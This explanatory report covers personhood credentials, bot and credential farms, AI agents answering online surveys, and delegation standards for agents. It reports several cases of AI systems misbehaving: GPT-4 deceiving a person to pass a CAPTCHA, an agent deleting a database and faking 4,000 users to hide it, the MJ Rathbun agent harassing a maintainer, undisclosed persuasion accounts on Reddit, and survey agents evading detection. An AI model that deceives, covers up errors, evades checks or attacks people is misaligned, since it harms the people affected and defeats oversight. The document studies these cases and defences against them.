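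The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit is the closest thing to a field test of undisclosed AI persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI comment. Some were based only on the post, some came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and some were tailored to the poster's likely age, gender, politics and other traits, which a second model had inferred from their earlier posts.

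The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that, according to the draft paper, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The human figure came from the forum's ordinary commenters, who chose which posts to answer, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators and users objected.

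According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. That is strong evidence against relying on readers to notice, but readers had only the text to judge by. Reddit could also compare addresses and account histories, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said it had detected many of the accounts. The researchers disclosed 13 accounts when they admitted to the experiment, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

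The experiment deceived people about who was speaking. It wasn't a swarm, since some 15 comments a day can't create a false majority. The moderators complained that one account had posed as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Invented identities were prominent enough that *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments to study how the accounts used identity to gain authority. A forum can forbid people to invent a life story, with or without AI, but it usually can't tell when they do. A personhood credential wouldn't help much either, because each researcher could have used one to verify an account.

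### Can a rule against manipulation avoid counting people?

A thousand villagers and one developer with a thousand accounts could, in principle, post exactly the same messages at the same times. The only difference would be the number of people behind the accounts. This suggests that nobody can define the offence without referring to whether each account belongs to a different person. If so, signals from how accounts behave can't fully replace checks for human users, however good those signals become.

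An opponent could reply that a platform should punish coordination no matter who is behind it, much as US ticket law applies to brokers whether or not they use bots.

A general ban on coordination would catch the wrong people, though. Suppose a residents' group emails a template to its members, and 1,000 of them post it that evening. They have coordinated closely, but each of them opposes the road, and most people would call this a petition. The developer's agents might write in a thousand different voices over three months and show little sign of coordination. The platform could narrow its rule to accounts that falsely appear independent, but it would then have to count people again, because accounts falsely appear independent when fewer people are making the decisions than readers would think.

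Whether each account has a different owner doesn't quite capture the offence either. If the developer paid 1,000 real people to post, every account would have its own human owner and could carry a valid credential, but all the posts would result from a single decision. This matters because, as Schroeder and colleagues explain, a crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's, but this depends on people judging independently. Readers want to know how many people reached the same view for themselves, and the number of distinct people posting it is only an upper limit.

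The argument from uniqueness is correct about definitions but weaker on enforcement. The FTC built its case against the ticket broker on purchases, cards and phone numbers, without a register of unique humans. A platform can enforce a rule of one voice per person with the same sort of evidence, without asking every user to prove anything.

Whether that is good enough depends on how soon the platform needs the answer. A social network deciding which posts to promote can give a suspicious cluster of 1,000 accounts the weight of only a few, then restore their full weight if the suspicion proves wrong. The organisers of a poll that closes tonight can't correct the count later, and neither could those of the net neutrality consultation. When a count leads directly to a decision, the organiser needs a limit on accounts before anyone takes part, which personhood credentials are meant to provide.

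### Surveys, where the human is the point

Survey researchers have a different problem, because an agent can ruin their data without doing anything abusive. Even if it answers every question carefully, never contradicts itself and submits only one response, its answers don't give researchers the information about people that the survey was meant to collect.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person. The program supplied OpenAI's o4-mini model with the person's age, income, education, home state and other details, along with the model's earlier answers. A separate part of the program read the survey pages and entered the answers at a human pace, with typing errors and corrections. The agent's instructions were about 500 words long and contained no answers to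 particular questions.

Surveys commonly include attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain option, to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood's agent failed only 10 of 6,000 such checks. When questions asked for something a language model can easily produce but most people can't, such as computer code or a passage of the US Constitution, it declined 97.7% of the time. It made more spelling mistakes when playing characters with less education, and when playing characters over 65, it reported spending no time at their children's sports events because the children had grown up.

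Very few such agents could change the result of a close poll. If one candidate leads by one point in a poll of 1,600 people, the lead is 16 people, and 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and found that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed who was ahead. An attacker would still need accounts with the polling company, and the company would have to select those accounts for the poll. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

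Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) give this obstacle more weight in *Reply to Westwood*, arguing that it is far easier to complete one survey than to remain on a survey platform, which tracks each participant's identity, devices and past answers and looks for anomalies across its members. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, one of these platforms, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. But the distinction is sound, because Westwood didn't test whether the agent could get past a platform's own controls.

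Conduct signals of this kind catch some AI use. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. They added several checks to the main study, including two CAPTCHAs and an instruction in white text that only software would read. Sixteen participants obeyed the hidden instruction, but only two of them had a low reCAPTCHA v3 score. A few others passed all the checks but gave identical nonsensical answers, which the team could spot only by comparing participants.

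Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. They gave one survey containing 12 tests for AI to participants on seven platforms, to several kinds of agent and to 211 people who took it in person. The in-person group showed that many people fail some of the tests, so the team kept the five that worked best and flagged any respondent who failed at least one. This flagged every commercial agent given simple instructions and 2.4% of the in-person group.

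The results also show how base rates work in practice. If the five tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people on each platform, the share of correct flags would vary widely:

| Platform | Participants flagged | Implied share of agents | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% | 61% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 17.6% | 90% |
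| CloudResearch with MTurk | 41.0% | 39.5% | 96% |

The low figures are uncertain. About five of the 211 people failed a test, and the difference between them and Prolific's participants was not statistically significant, so Prolific may have had no agents. People at home may also trigger a flag themselves by looking up an answer or pasting text. The high figure for MTurk is harder to explain without agents, and the flagged responses there affected the findings. MTurk participants rated using AI in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues removed those responses.

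The team also asked outside experts to build agents that could evade detection. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey all failed. The final agent from an expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey was never caught, although it didn't try to evade reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned only $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was too slow and expensive to make money.

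That is reassuring about people who fill in surveys for the fee, but much less reassuring about anyone who wants to change a poll's result. At $6.23 each, the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's most demanding case would cost about $324 to run. The accounts would cost extra, but a political campaign or a foreign government could easily afford the total.

The tests that worked best for Zhang and colleagues were human checks. The most effective one examined typing, an interaction signal, and others relied on hidden instructions or on questions too hard for most people. Newer research is looking for other differences between humans and AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in patterns across all of a person's answers as well as in single ones. *Just Be Human* (2026) looks for the biases that affect human thinking, and tests this approach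 against a copy of Westwood's agent. The copy leaves out the layer that types and clicks, so the test in effect assumes that the agent would imitate human typing and clicking perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues believe that enrolment procedures on platforms with low rates, such as Prolific, make it hard to launch many agents. But a participant who has passed every enrolment check can still let an agent do the work. When a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser through the survey and gave it detailed instructions on avoiding detection, a third of the completed responses passed all five tests, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

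## Do personhood credentials stay with their owners?

A personhood credential shows that somebody enrolled, but not who is using it now. The owner may have sold it, rented it out, lost it to a thief or given it up under threat. The issuer may also have enrolled somebody who doesn't exist.

Puzzle-solving farms already let software get past checks by using people to pass them. When a script reaches a CAPTCHA, it sends the puzzle to a service such as 2captcha, a worker solves it, and the script enters the answer. Software can also find its own helpers. Adler and colleagues recount a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 pretended to have a disability so that a sceptical person would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

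Van Deventer (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, predicted that personhood credentials would bring a modern version of these farms. In a "PHC farm", people keep unlocking their credentials for an AI system, which presents them as if it were the owner. The prediction appeared in August 2024 on a mailing list of the W3C, which sets web standards. Onofri (2024), of the W3C, replied that careful enrolment, such as a visit to a police station, can establish who receives a credential but not who presents it later. The credential may be on a phone in a farm, or on its owner's phone, where malicious software uses it. Onofri compared this to a court case, where showing that a suspect's computer did something does not show that the suspect was using it.

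### Three replies and what they cost

Adler and colleagues also expected farms to appear wherever one credential could verify unlimited accounts. Their main remedy is to limit how many accounts each credential can open on a service. A puzzle worker can help open hundreds of accounts on the same site in a day, but a credential holder can open only one, so the farm must recruit another person for each additional account. Honest users lose little, though someone who wants separate work and private accounts on the same service may not be able to have both.

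This limit applies to each service separately, so a farm can use the same person on a hundred services without any of them detecting it. Van Deventer asked whether a total limit might help, such as two uses an hour and ten a day, and how anyone could enforce it. In principle, the phone could compute a one-time tag from its secret, the date and a counter that stops at ten, and services could check a shared list for repeats. But every service would then depend on that list, and an honest person who needed an eleventh use would have to wait a day. The limit would barely hinder a farm, since ten uses a day still allow 3,650 new accounts a year per person, each on a different service.

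A second way to discourage the sale of credentials is to make them expire. A credential that lasts a month is worth little to a buyer unless the seller enrols again and hands over the new one. Honest users have to renew just as often, which is a nuisance even if it takes only a few taps, and a serious burden if they have to travel.

A third way to keep credentials with their owners is to check repeatedly that the person who enrolled still holds them. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes two methods World has proposed: a return visit to an Orb, or face recognition on the user's phone. The visit requires time and travel. Face recognition is quicker, but World concedes in its white paper that it can't fully trust the phone to run the right code or to send a genuine camera image. Adler and colleagues add that such checks are hard to carry out without weakening privacy,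 so some issuers may find short expiry dates easier.

Expiry and repeated checks work best when the owner is unwilling to cooperate or has lost interest. An owner the farm is paying can renew the credential and pass the face scan every time.

### Idena, where people kept coming back

The best evidence of this comes from Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of its cryptocurrency. Its repeated checks were unusually strict. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles within two minutes. This prevented anyone from taking the test for one account and then another, which was the second weakness Douceur found. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that an exceptionally quick person could manage two or three accounts. They report that bots failed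 to create fake accounts during the period they studied, which ended in May 2022.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this money, but withdrawing it destroyed the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the money just after the sale and leave the buyer with an unverified account.

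People rented out their Idena accounts to operators, who paid them to solve the puzzles, controlled the accounts and collected the rewards. Between January 2020 and May 2022, the reward per session ranged from $1.60 to $98, with a median of $14. The paper puts the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay local wages for half an hour's work and keep most of the reward. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people. An Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants used modified software that hid their own account keys from them.

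Idena's transactions are public, so Ohlhaver and colleagues could look for signs of shared control. From March 2021, Idena let accounts register together in pools, and the team examined all 31 pools that had ever received more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted simultaneously or one right after another, and for rewards that went to the operator and were never returned. With minor exceptions, all 31 pools showed both signs. The team then counted pools that sent each other money as one operation, which left 23 operations. By May 2022, those 23 controlled at least 40% of the network's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts.

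The records are good evidence of who held the keys, but they don't show what participants had agreed to. The paper argues that most were "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given up. It cites operators' messages, weak legal protection in the countries involved, and the absence of complaints, lawsuits or adverts for honest key-keeping services. Their absence could also mean that people were content with a few dollars for half an hour. Nikulin founded Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens.

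Coercion is even harder to detect from such records. One Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether the children were paid or thought it was a game. A credential would produce the same valid proof in either case.

Idena tried to warn participants by putting watermarks on the puzzle pages, with little effect. Giving each pool only one vote worked better. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but 2.4% of the votes. That remedy depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same pool, and personhood credentials are designed to hide this across services. For the same reason, an outside researcher could not repeat the Idena study on personhood credentials.

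Idena is an imperfect guide to other systems because it paid every account, which gave operators a reason to rent as many as they could. A credential that only opens a forum account would be worth renting only if somebody wanted forum accounts. But Idena's experience is relevant to any issuer, because people still rented out their accounts after measures had discouraged sales.

### Sales and theft

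People have traded World IDs, the personhood credentials issued by World. In May 2023, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, who could not sign up there, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The company, then called Worldcoin, told The Block that it knew of "a few hundred instances" in which someone had induced people to enrol and have their World ID sent to another person's app. According to Gizmodo, the company said that buyers were getting these IDs and that no iris scans had been sold.

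Five hundred such sales would be about 0.03% of the 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, but the company could count only the sales it had noticed. The price is also uncertain, because BlockBeats had not established whether the scans were genuine or had worked, as Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* pointed out. In 2026 the crypto investigator ZachXBT argued that a black market in verified accounts had undermined World's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. His accusation doesn't measure the size of that market.

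An issuer can make buying a credential risky by letting people cancel theirs and get a new one. The seller could then do this after the sale, which would make the buyer's copy worthless. World planned to let people replace their credentials by returning to an Orb, but Ohlhaver and colleagues found no sign that it had offered this by December 2023. Replacement would also help victims of theft and coercion. It would do much less to prevent rental, because an owner who receives a payment every month has a reason not to cancel the credential.

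The owner of a stolen credential has to notice the theft before cancelling it. If malicious software uses the credential to open an account on a dating site that the owner never visits, the owner may not notice until they try to join the site, perhaps years later, and learn that the one account they are allowed is already taken.

### When the issuer's count is wrong

In June 2025, Terence Kwok, founder of the World competitor Humanity Protocol, said in a leaked conversation that users had created nine million "Human IDs" and that "quite a lot" were bots. He said close to a million people had actually been verified. The company's website was advertising more than six million IDs with the slogan "one human at a time", according to DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets*.

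Anyone could create a Human ID by linking a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts. Users needed a palm scan only to claim rewards, such as a share of the 1.2 billion tokens the company planned to give away. The figures therefore don't show that bots beat the palm scan, and DL News corrected its article to say that an unverified user isn't necessarily a bot. Trusting an issuer's label is still dangerous, because a service that accepted any Human ID would have accepted about eight unverified IDs for each verified one.

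A year later, attackers obtained seven of Humanity Protocol's private keys, which a developer had backed up on a malware-infected computer. They used the keys to create 300 million new tokens, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach*. The theft came to $36 million, and within weeks Kwok said the company was moving away from identity towards AI products for businesses, according to The Block's *Humanity Protocol repositions toward enterprise AI after $36 million hack, founder says*.

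The reported losses were financial, but an issuer that was as careless with its signing key would expose its credentials to forgery. The change of business is also a warning, because services that rely on an issuer need to know what happens to its credentials if it turns to other business.

### Agents that hire people

An AI agent can't enrol in person for a credential that requires an iris scan, but it may be able to pay someone to do so. DiResta describes agents that acquire phone numbers and give people tasks in the physical world through a service called RentAHuman. DiResta also cites the researcher Umang Bhatt, who has written about agents recruiting people to observe the offline world for them. Recruiting people to enrol for credentials would take the same skills.

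The agent would still need a new person for each credential from a given issuer, so the limit on credentials would hold. But it could take over the work of running a farm, which includes finding thousands of people, explaining the task, paying them and reminding them when a credential is about to expire. Idena's operators did this for hundreds of people at a time. An agent could hold all of those conversations at once, in each person's own language. This could bring the cost of a farm close to the pay its members are willing to accept.

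### What 10,000 accounts would cost

Phone verification is the obvious comparison, because there is already a large market for getting round it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper published in *Science* in December 2025, introduced an index of what sellers charge to receive the code that a platform texts to a new user. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 sellers, chose the ten with the most web traffic and used four at a time to calculate daily prices. The figures below are for the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

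For the credentials, suppose that a service accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, and that it costs $30 to rent a credential for as long as the operator needs it. The operator needs 10,000 credentials and at least 3,334 people:

| Proof used for each account | Price each | Cost of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| UK phone number | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| US phone number | $0.26 | $2,600 |
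| US phone number, if only 21% of attempts work and failures cost the same | $1.24 | $12,400 |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Rented credential | $30 | $300,000 |

The third row accounts for failed attempts. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, largely because platforms can recognise many virtual numbers. Even with failures included, the credentials cost about 24 times as much. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs of phone verification were "absolutely trivial".

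Newer prices support much the same conclusion. In April 2026, 5sim, one of the sellers in the index, charged $0.42 for a US number for WhatsApp, according to *SMS-Activate Alternative* (2026), a comparison by Twoline, which also sells phone numbers. At that price, 10,000 numbers would cost $4,200.

Japan is an encouraging case for credentials. The researchers attribute the high price of fake accounts there to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. This suggests that tying a check to something scarce makes fake accounts more expensive, though the index doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

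The $30 price per credential is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from reported sales, and renting a credential by the month could cost far more over a year. But $30 could also be much too high, because Idena's operators made money from rewards that were sometimes as low as $2 a session, so they must have paid people less than that. At $2 per credential, the 10,000 accounts would cost $20,000.

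A farm can also spread its costs over many services. If R is the rent for a credential, k the number of accounts it allows per service and n the number of services where the farm uses it, then

**cost per account = R / (k × n)**

If a farm rents a credential for $30 and uses it to open one account on each of 100 services, it pays $0.30 per account, roughly what a US phone number costs now. Sellers of phone numbers already work this way. Anton Dek, another of the Cambridge researchers, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover its cost on popular apps and profit from the rest. The farm would need customers for all those accounts, but the privacy of the credentials would help it by preventing the services from linking the accounts to each other.

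However many services the farm supplies, it still needs 3,334 people for 10,000 accounts on any one of them, and any of those people might talk to a journalist or cancel the credential. Idena shows that recruiting so many people is difficult but possible, since 23 operations together controlled some 6,000 accounts on that little-known network. Large orders might also push up the price, because a farm can't increase the supply of people as a factory can increase the supply of SIM cards. In the month before national elections, the average price of a verification rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because of extra demand.

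With the same assumptions, credentials affect the attacks discussed so far very differently:

| Attack | Credentials and people needed | Cost at $30 each | Does it still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam that earns five cents per account | One credential per account | $30 per account | No, and not at $0.30 either |
| The college student's 7.7 million comments on net neutrality | 7.7 million credentials, about 2.6 million people | $231 million | No |
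| 1,000 extra votes in an online poll | 1,000 credentials, 334 people | $30,000 | Only if the result is worth that much to someone |
| 52 fake respondents in an election survey | 52 credentials, 18 people | $1,560 | Yes for a campaign, if the polling company selects them |
| 49 accounts for one Taylor Swift concert | 49 credentials, 17 people | $1,470 | Yes, since the tickets resold for $119,227 |

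Credentials make attacks unprofitable if they need many accounts and earn little from each, including most spam and flooding of public consultations. Even at $2 per rented credential, the student's comments would have cost more than $15 million. Attacks that need only a few dozen valuable accounts remain profitable. A ticket broker could treat the rent as a small business expense, and a romance scammer who expects to take thousands of dollars from one victim could easily afford another $30 after each ban.

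## Agents that act with a person's permission

To a ticket site, a fan who lets an AI assistant use their credential looks much like a member of a credential farm. In both cases, software presents a credential whose owner is absent. The difference is whose purposes the software serves. The fan has delegated the purchase, and delegation here means a verifiable, limited and revocable grant of authority from a principal to an agent. Before checking such a grant, a site needs to know whether it has any reason to treat the agent differently from the fan.

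### The argument that agent and principal are one

In April 2024, members of a W3C mailing list on digital credentials were discussing bots. One of them was happy to deal with a bot as long as he could be sure that it was one, and ideally check its vendor and training data. Gropper (2024) objected. A recent workshop session had asked whether proof of humanity should apply to a personal AI, and the group "could not think of a single reason" to distinguish between a person and an AI that the person controls. Karp (2024) agreed, in a reply made up entirely of questions. Put as an argument, their position is roughly this:

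1. Services don't demand proof of humanity from other software that people use, such as a browser.
2. A personal AI is also software that carries out what its principal wants.
3. The principal is responsible for the result either way.
4. A service that admits the principal therefore has no good reason to turn away the agent.

Gropper also worried that such a rule, a "CAPTCHA on steroids," would leave corporations free to use AI while individuals had to manage without it. Gropper asked whether society would end up treating personal technology the way sport treats doping.

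The third step can be true without the fourth. A driver is responsible for whatever they drive, but a park can still admit bicycles and keep out lorries. The argument also assumes that the principal controls the agent and that somebody knows who the principal is, but a website that receives a request doesn't know who the principal is or whether they control the agent.

### Speed, obedience and attention

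Agents can change the effect of an action just by doing it more often. Suppose 5,000 fans want returned tickets to a sold-out concert. If each fan checks the page by hand three times a day, the site gets 15,000 visits a day. If each has an agent that checks every ten seconds, the site gets 43.2 million visits a day, or 500 a second, even though every agent acts for a well-behaved person.

A cap on visits per person would deal with the load, and it could apply equally to people and agents. Fairness is harder to ensure in a first-come, first-served sale. Gropper's comparison with doping is less absurd here than it first seems, because such a sale is a race that fans without agents would hardly ever win. The site could draw lots instead, which would make speed irrelevant. Public consultations have a similar problem. Officials could once assume that somebody who wrote a long comment cared about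 the subject, but an agent could keep to a limit of one comment per person on each consultation and still file one on every open consultation for a principal who has read none of them.

Agents also do things that their principals never asked for. DiResta mentions one that deleted a company's production database by mistake and then created 4,000 fake users to cover it up. Others obey the wrong person. When scammers asked Meta's AI chatbot for help, it added email addresses to other people's accounts, and the scammers used them to reset the passwords and take over the accounts. Whoever set the software to work may still be responsible, as Karp could argue, but holding them responsible doesn't undo the damage. A service therefore has good reason to ask the principal to confirm an agent's riskier actions, such as a large payment.

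The hardest cases for Gropper and Karp are those where people want human attention. A member of a WhatsApp group that DiResta belongs to gave an agent access to their account. The agent answered a thread on the member's behalf in a noticeably different style, and said it was a bot when somebody asked. The moderator removed it and made the group humans-only. Everyone knew who was responsible, the agent had answered honestly and DiResta reports no damage, but the members wanted to talk to their friend. People don't always object, though. The participants in a webinar that DiResta ran let an AI notetaker stay.

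Open-source projects sometimes reserve easy tasks for newcomers to learn on, and an agent that completes one defeats that purpose even if its code is perfect. Caps and confirmations can deal with most of the problems caused by agents acting too fast or disobeying instructions, but they don't help people who wanted a human to take part.

### MJ Rathbun and attribution collapse

Karp's argument depends on others being able to find a human responsible for the agent. The dispute between the agent MJ Rathbun and the charting project matplotlib shows what can happen when they can't. After the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the agent's code, it wrote that he had done so "because of who I am" and that the code would have made the software faster. It then found his personal website, commented on his other work and called him weak and insecure. According to DiResta, the agent's instruction file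 described it as important and "a scientific programming God".

Shambaugh thought the attack had failed, because he already had a public presence and the bot had little reach. But he warned that later generations of agents could make such attacks a serious threat. He wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible".

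DiResta uses the case to illustrate "attribution collapse". For MJ Rathbun, the three roles that outsiders can't tell apart would be:

- **As a person.** The agent passes for a human programmer, and readers think that an angry colleague wrote the post.
- **For a person.** The operator told the agent to criticise anyone who rejected its code. The post is then the operator's own in all but the typing.
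- **In place of a person.** The operator wanted the agent to contribute code, and the agent settled on a personal attack by itself.

Shambaugh would have seen much the same blog post whether the operator ordered the attack or left the agent unsupervised, but ordering it is malicious, while a lack of supervision may only be careless. The instruction file makes this distinction less clear, because an operator who gives an agent a grandiose personality has some responsibility for what it does as a result.

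A personhood credential would have shown at most that some human was behind MJ Rathbun, which nobody doubted. Shambaugh needed to know who that human was, or at least have a way to hold them accountable. He also needed to know what they had authorised.

### Requests signed by the operator

Several mechanisms could supply part of this information. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, shows which company runs an agent. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) explains how it works. For a fan whose agent runs on an AI company's servers, the steps would be:

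1. The AI company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a set address on its own website, which it registers with Cloudflare.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. It attaches the signature, the address of the public key, a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, and an expiry time.
3. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for the ticket site, checks that it knows the key and that the signature hasn't expired. It then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the request.
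4. If it does, the ticket site can apply whatever rule it has for that company's agents.

These signatures are a big improvement on the older methods of identifying a program, which were to trust the name it gives itself or to recognise its internet address. Anyone can fake a name, and an address may change or be shared by several services. Each signature has an expiry time, which limits how long a thief could reuse a copy. In Cloudflare's example, the signature lasts about three hours and covers the name of the website but not the particular page, so a copy would work anywhere on that site until it expired. The signatures use an elliptic curve of the size that Valsorda doubts, but an operator could switch to another kind of signature without asking its users to do anything.

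Web Bot Auth suits agents on a company's servers better than agents on people's own computers. If the fan ran the agent on a laptop, the laptop would also have to hold the company's private key, which the fan or malicious software could copy. The signature also identifies only the AI company, not the customer who sent the agent, so the ticket site can't tell whether a thousand requests come from a thousand fans or one reseller.

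### Tokens that limit what an agent may do

Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and sets the limits of the agent's authority. The fan's might contain:

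| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The fan, as confirmed by a login provider |
| Agent | The fan's shopping assistant |
| Scope | Buy up to two tickets to one named concert, for at most $300 in total |
| Expiry | Midnight on Friday |

The ticket site checks that the signatures are valid, that the token names the agent presenting it, and that the fan hasn't withdrawn it. The site then compares the order with the token's scope and refuses if the agent tries to buy three tickets or to buy on Saturday. If the fan sends two agents, the site can count their purchases against the same limit, because both tokens name the same principal.

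A scope works well for things that a computer can count. But the example token would still let an agent buy two seats behind a pillar, which the fan would not want. "Be polite" is even harder for a website to enforce. A token also restrains an agent only where somebody checks it. MJ Rathbun could have carried a token that only allowed it to submit code to matplotlib, and the project could have enforced that limit on its own pages. But the attack appeared on a blog, where nobody had a reason to check for that token.

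### Personhood lent to an agent

World's agent tools answer a narrower question, which is whether a verified human stands behind an agent at all. With AgentKit, which World released in 2026, someone who already has a World ID can share its proof of personhood with software:

1. The agent has its own key, which it uses to sign messages.
2. The owner approves the agent in World's app, and a public registry then links the agent's key to an anonymous number that stands for the owner.
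3. When the agent visits a site, it signs a message, and the site looks up its key in the registry.
4. The site learns that the agent has a verified owner, and it can see whether two agents have the same one.

Suppose a site offers three free searches per person. Someone who sends 1,000 agents would get only three free searches in total if all the agents trace back to one World ID. A limit of three per agent would allow 3,000. Tying the limit to the World ID restricts how much each person can use while letting people use agents openly.

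The owner approves the agent, not each of its actions, so the site can't tell whether the owner wanted a particular purchase. As with any personhood credential, the site doesn't learn the owner's name. Letting owners openly lend credentials to agents might also make it easier to rent them out secretly, because a farm member could approve the farm's agent once instead of repeatedly unlocking the credential.

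The three mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open | If the agent doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator sent the request | Whom the agent serves and what they allowed | Cloudflare falls back on ordinary bot detection |
| Delegation token | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | Whether the principal would want this particular action | An agent with its principal's password may pass for the principal |
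| World's AgentKit | That the agent has a verified owner | Who the owner is and what they wanted | The site can withhold what it reserves for verified owners |

### Why an agent might keep quiet

Agents can choose whether to declare themselves. Declaring improves an agent's chance of getting in only if sites admit declared agents more often than they fail to notice hidden ones. At present, declaring can reduce that chance. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare blocked only one agent, Manus, probably because it identified itself.

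Sites can encourage agents to declare themselves by giving them benefits that hidden agents don't get. For example, Cloudflare exempts bots in its verified programme from challenges, and a ticket site could offer declared agents faster pages or higher limits. But a site that bans every declared agent gives the others a reason to hide.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-known legal fight over undeclared agents concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon had complained about an earlier Perplexity service that bought goods through accounts that Perplexity managed. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that this could make it hard for customers to return their purchases. Perplexity stopped, but later released Comet without reaching an agreement with Amazon.

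Perplexity's position is close to Gropper's. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon insists that agents identify themselves and accept a site's decision on whether to admit them. Perplexity chose not to label its assistant's requests as coming from an AI agent, a label that would have let Amazon block them.

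Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court reasoned that customers had given the assistant permission but Amazon had not. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took full effect.

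On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The browser then communicates with Amazon, which Perplexity's servers never do directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon.

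The ruling seems to give limited support to the view that agent and principal are one. Smith wrote that it did not create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. Amazon also remains free to restrict agents through its terms of service, so it can still have the right to refuse a customer's agent even if, as Karp argues, the customer is the responsible party.

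The result also depends on where the agent runs. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, developers run a greater legal risk if their agents don't go through the user's computer. If one agent ran through a customer's computer and another ran on a remote server, they could make identical purchases for that customer, but only the second might expose its developer to a hacking claim. This distinction is odd, since customers don't know or care where the software runs.

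On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling in place after Amazon asked it to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The appeals court ruled only on the facts before it, so a different account of how Perplexity's assistant works could reopen even the hacking claims.

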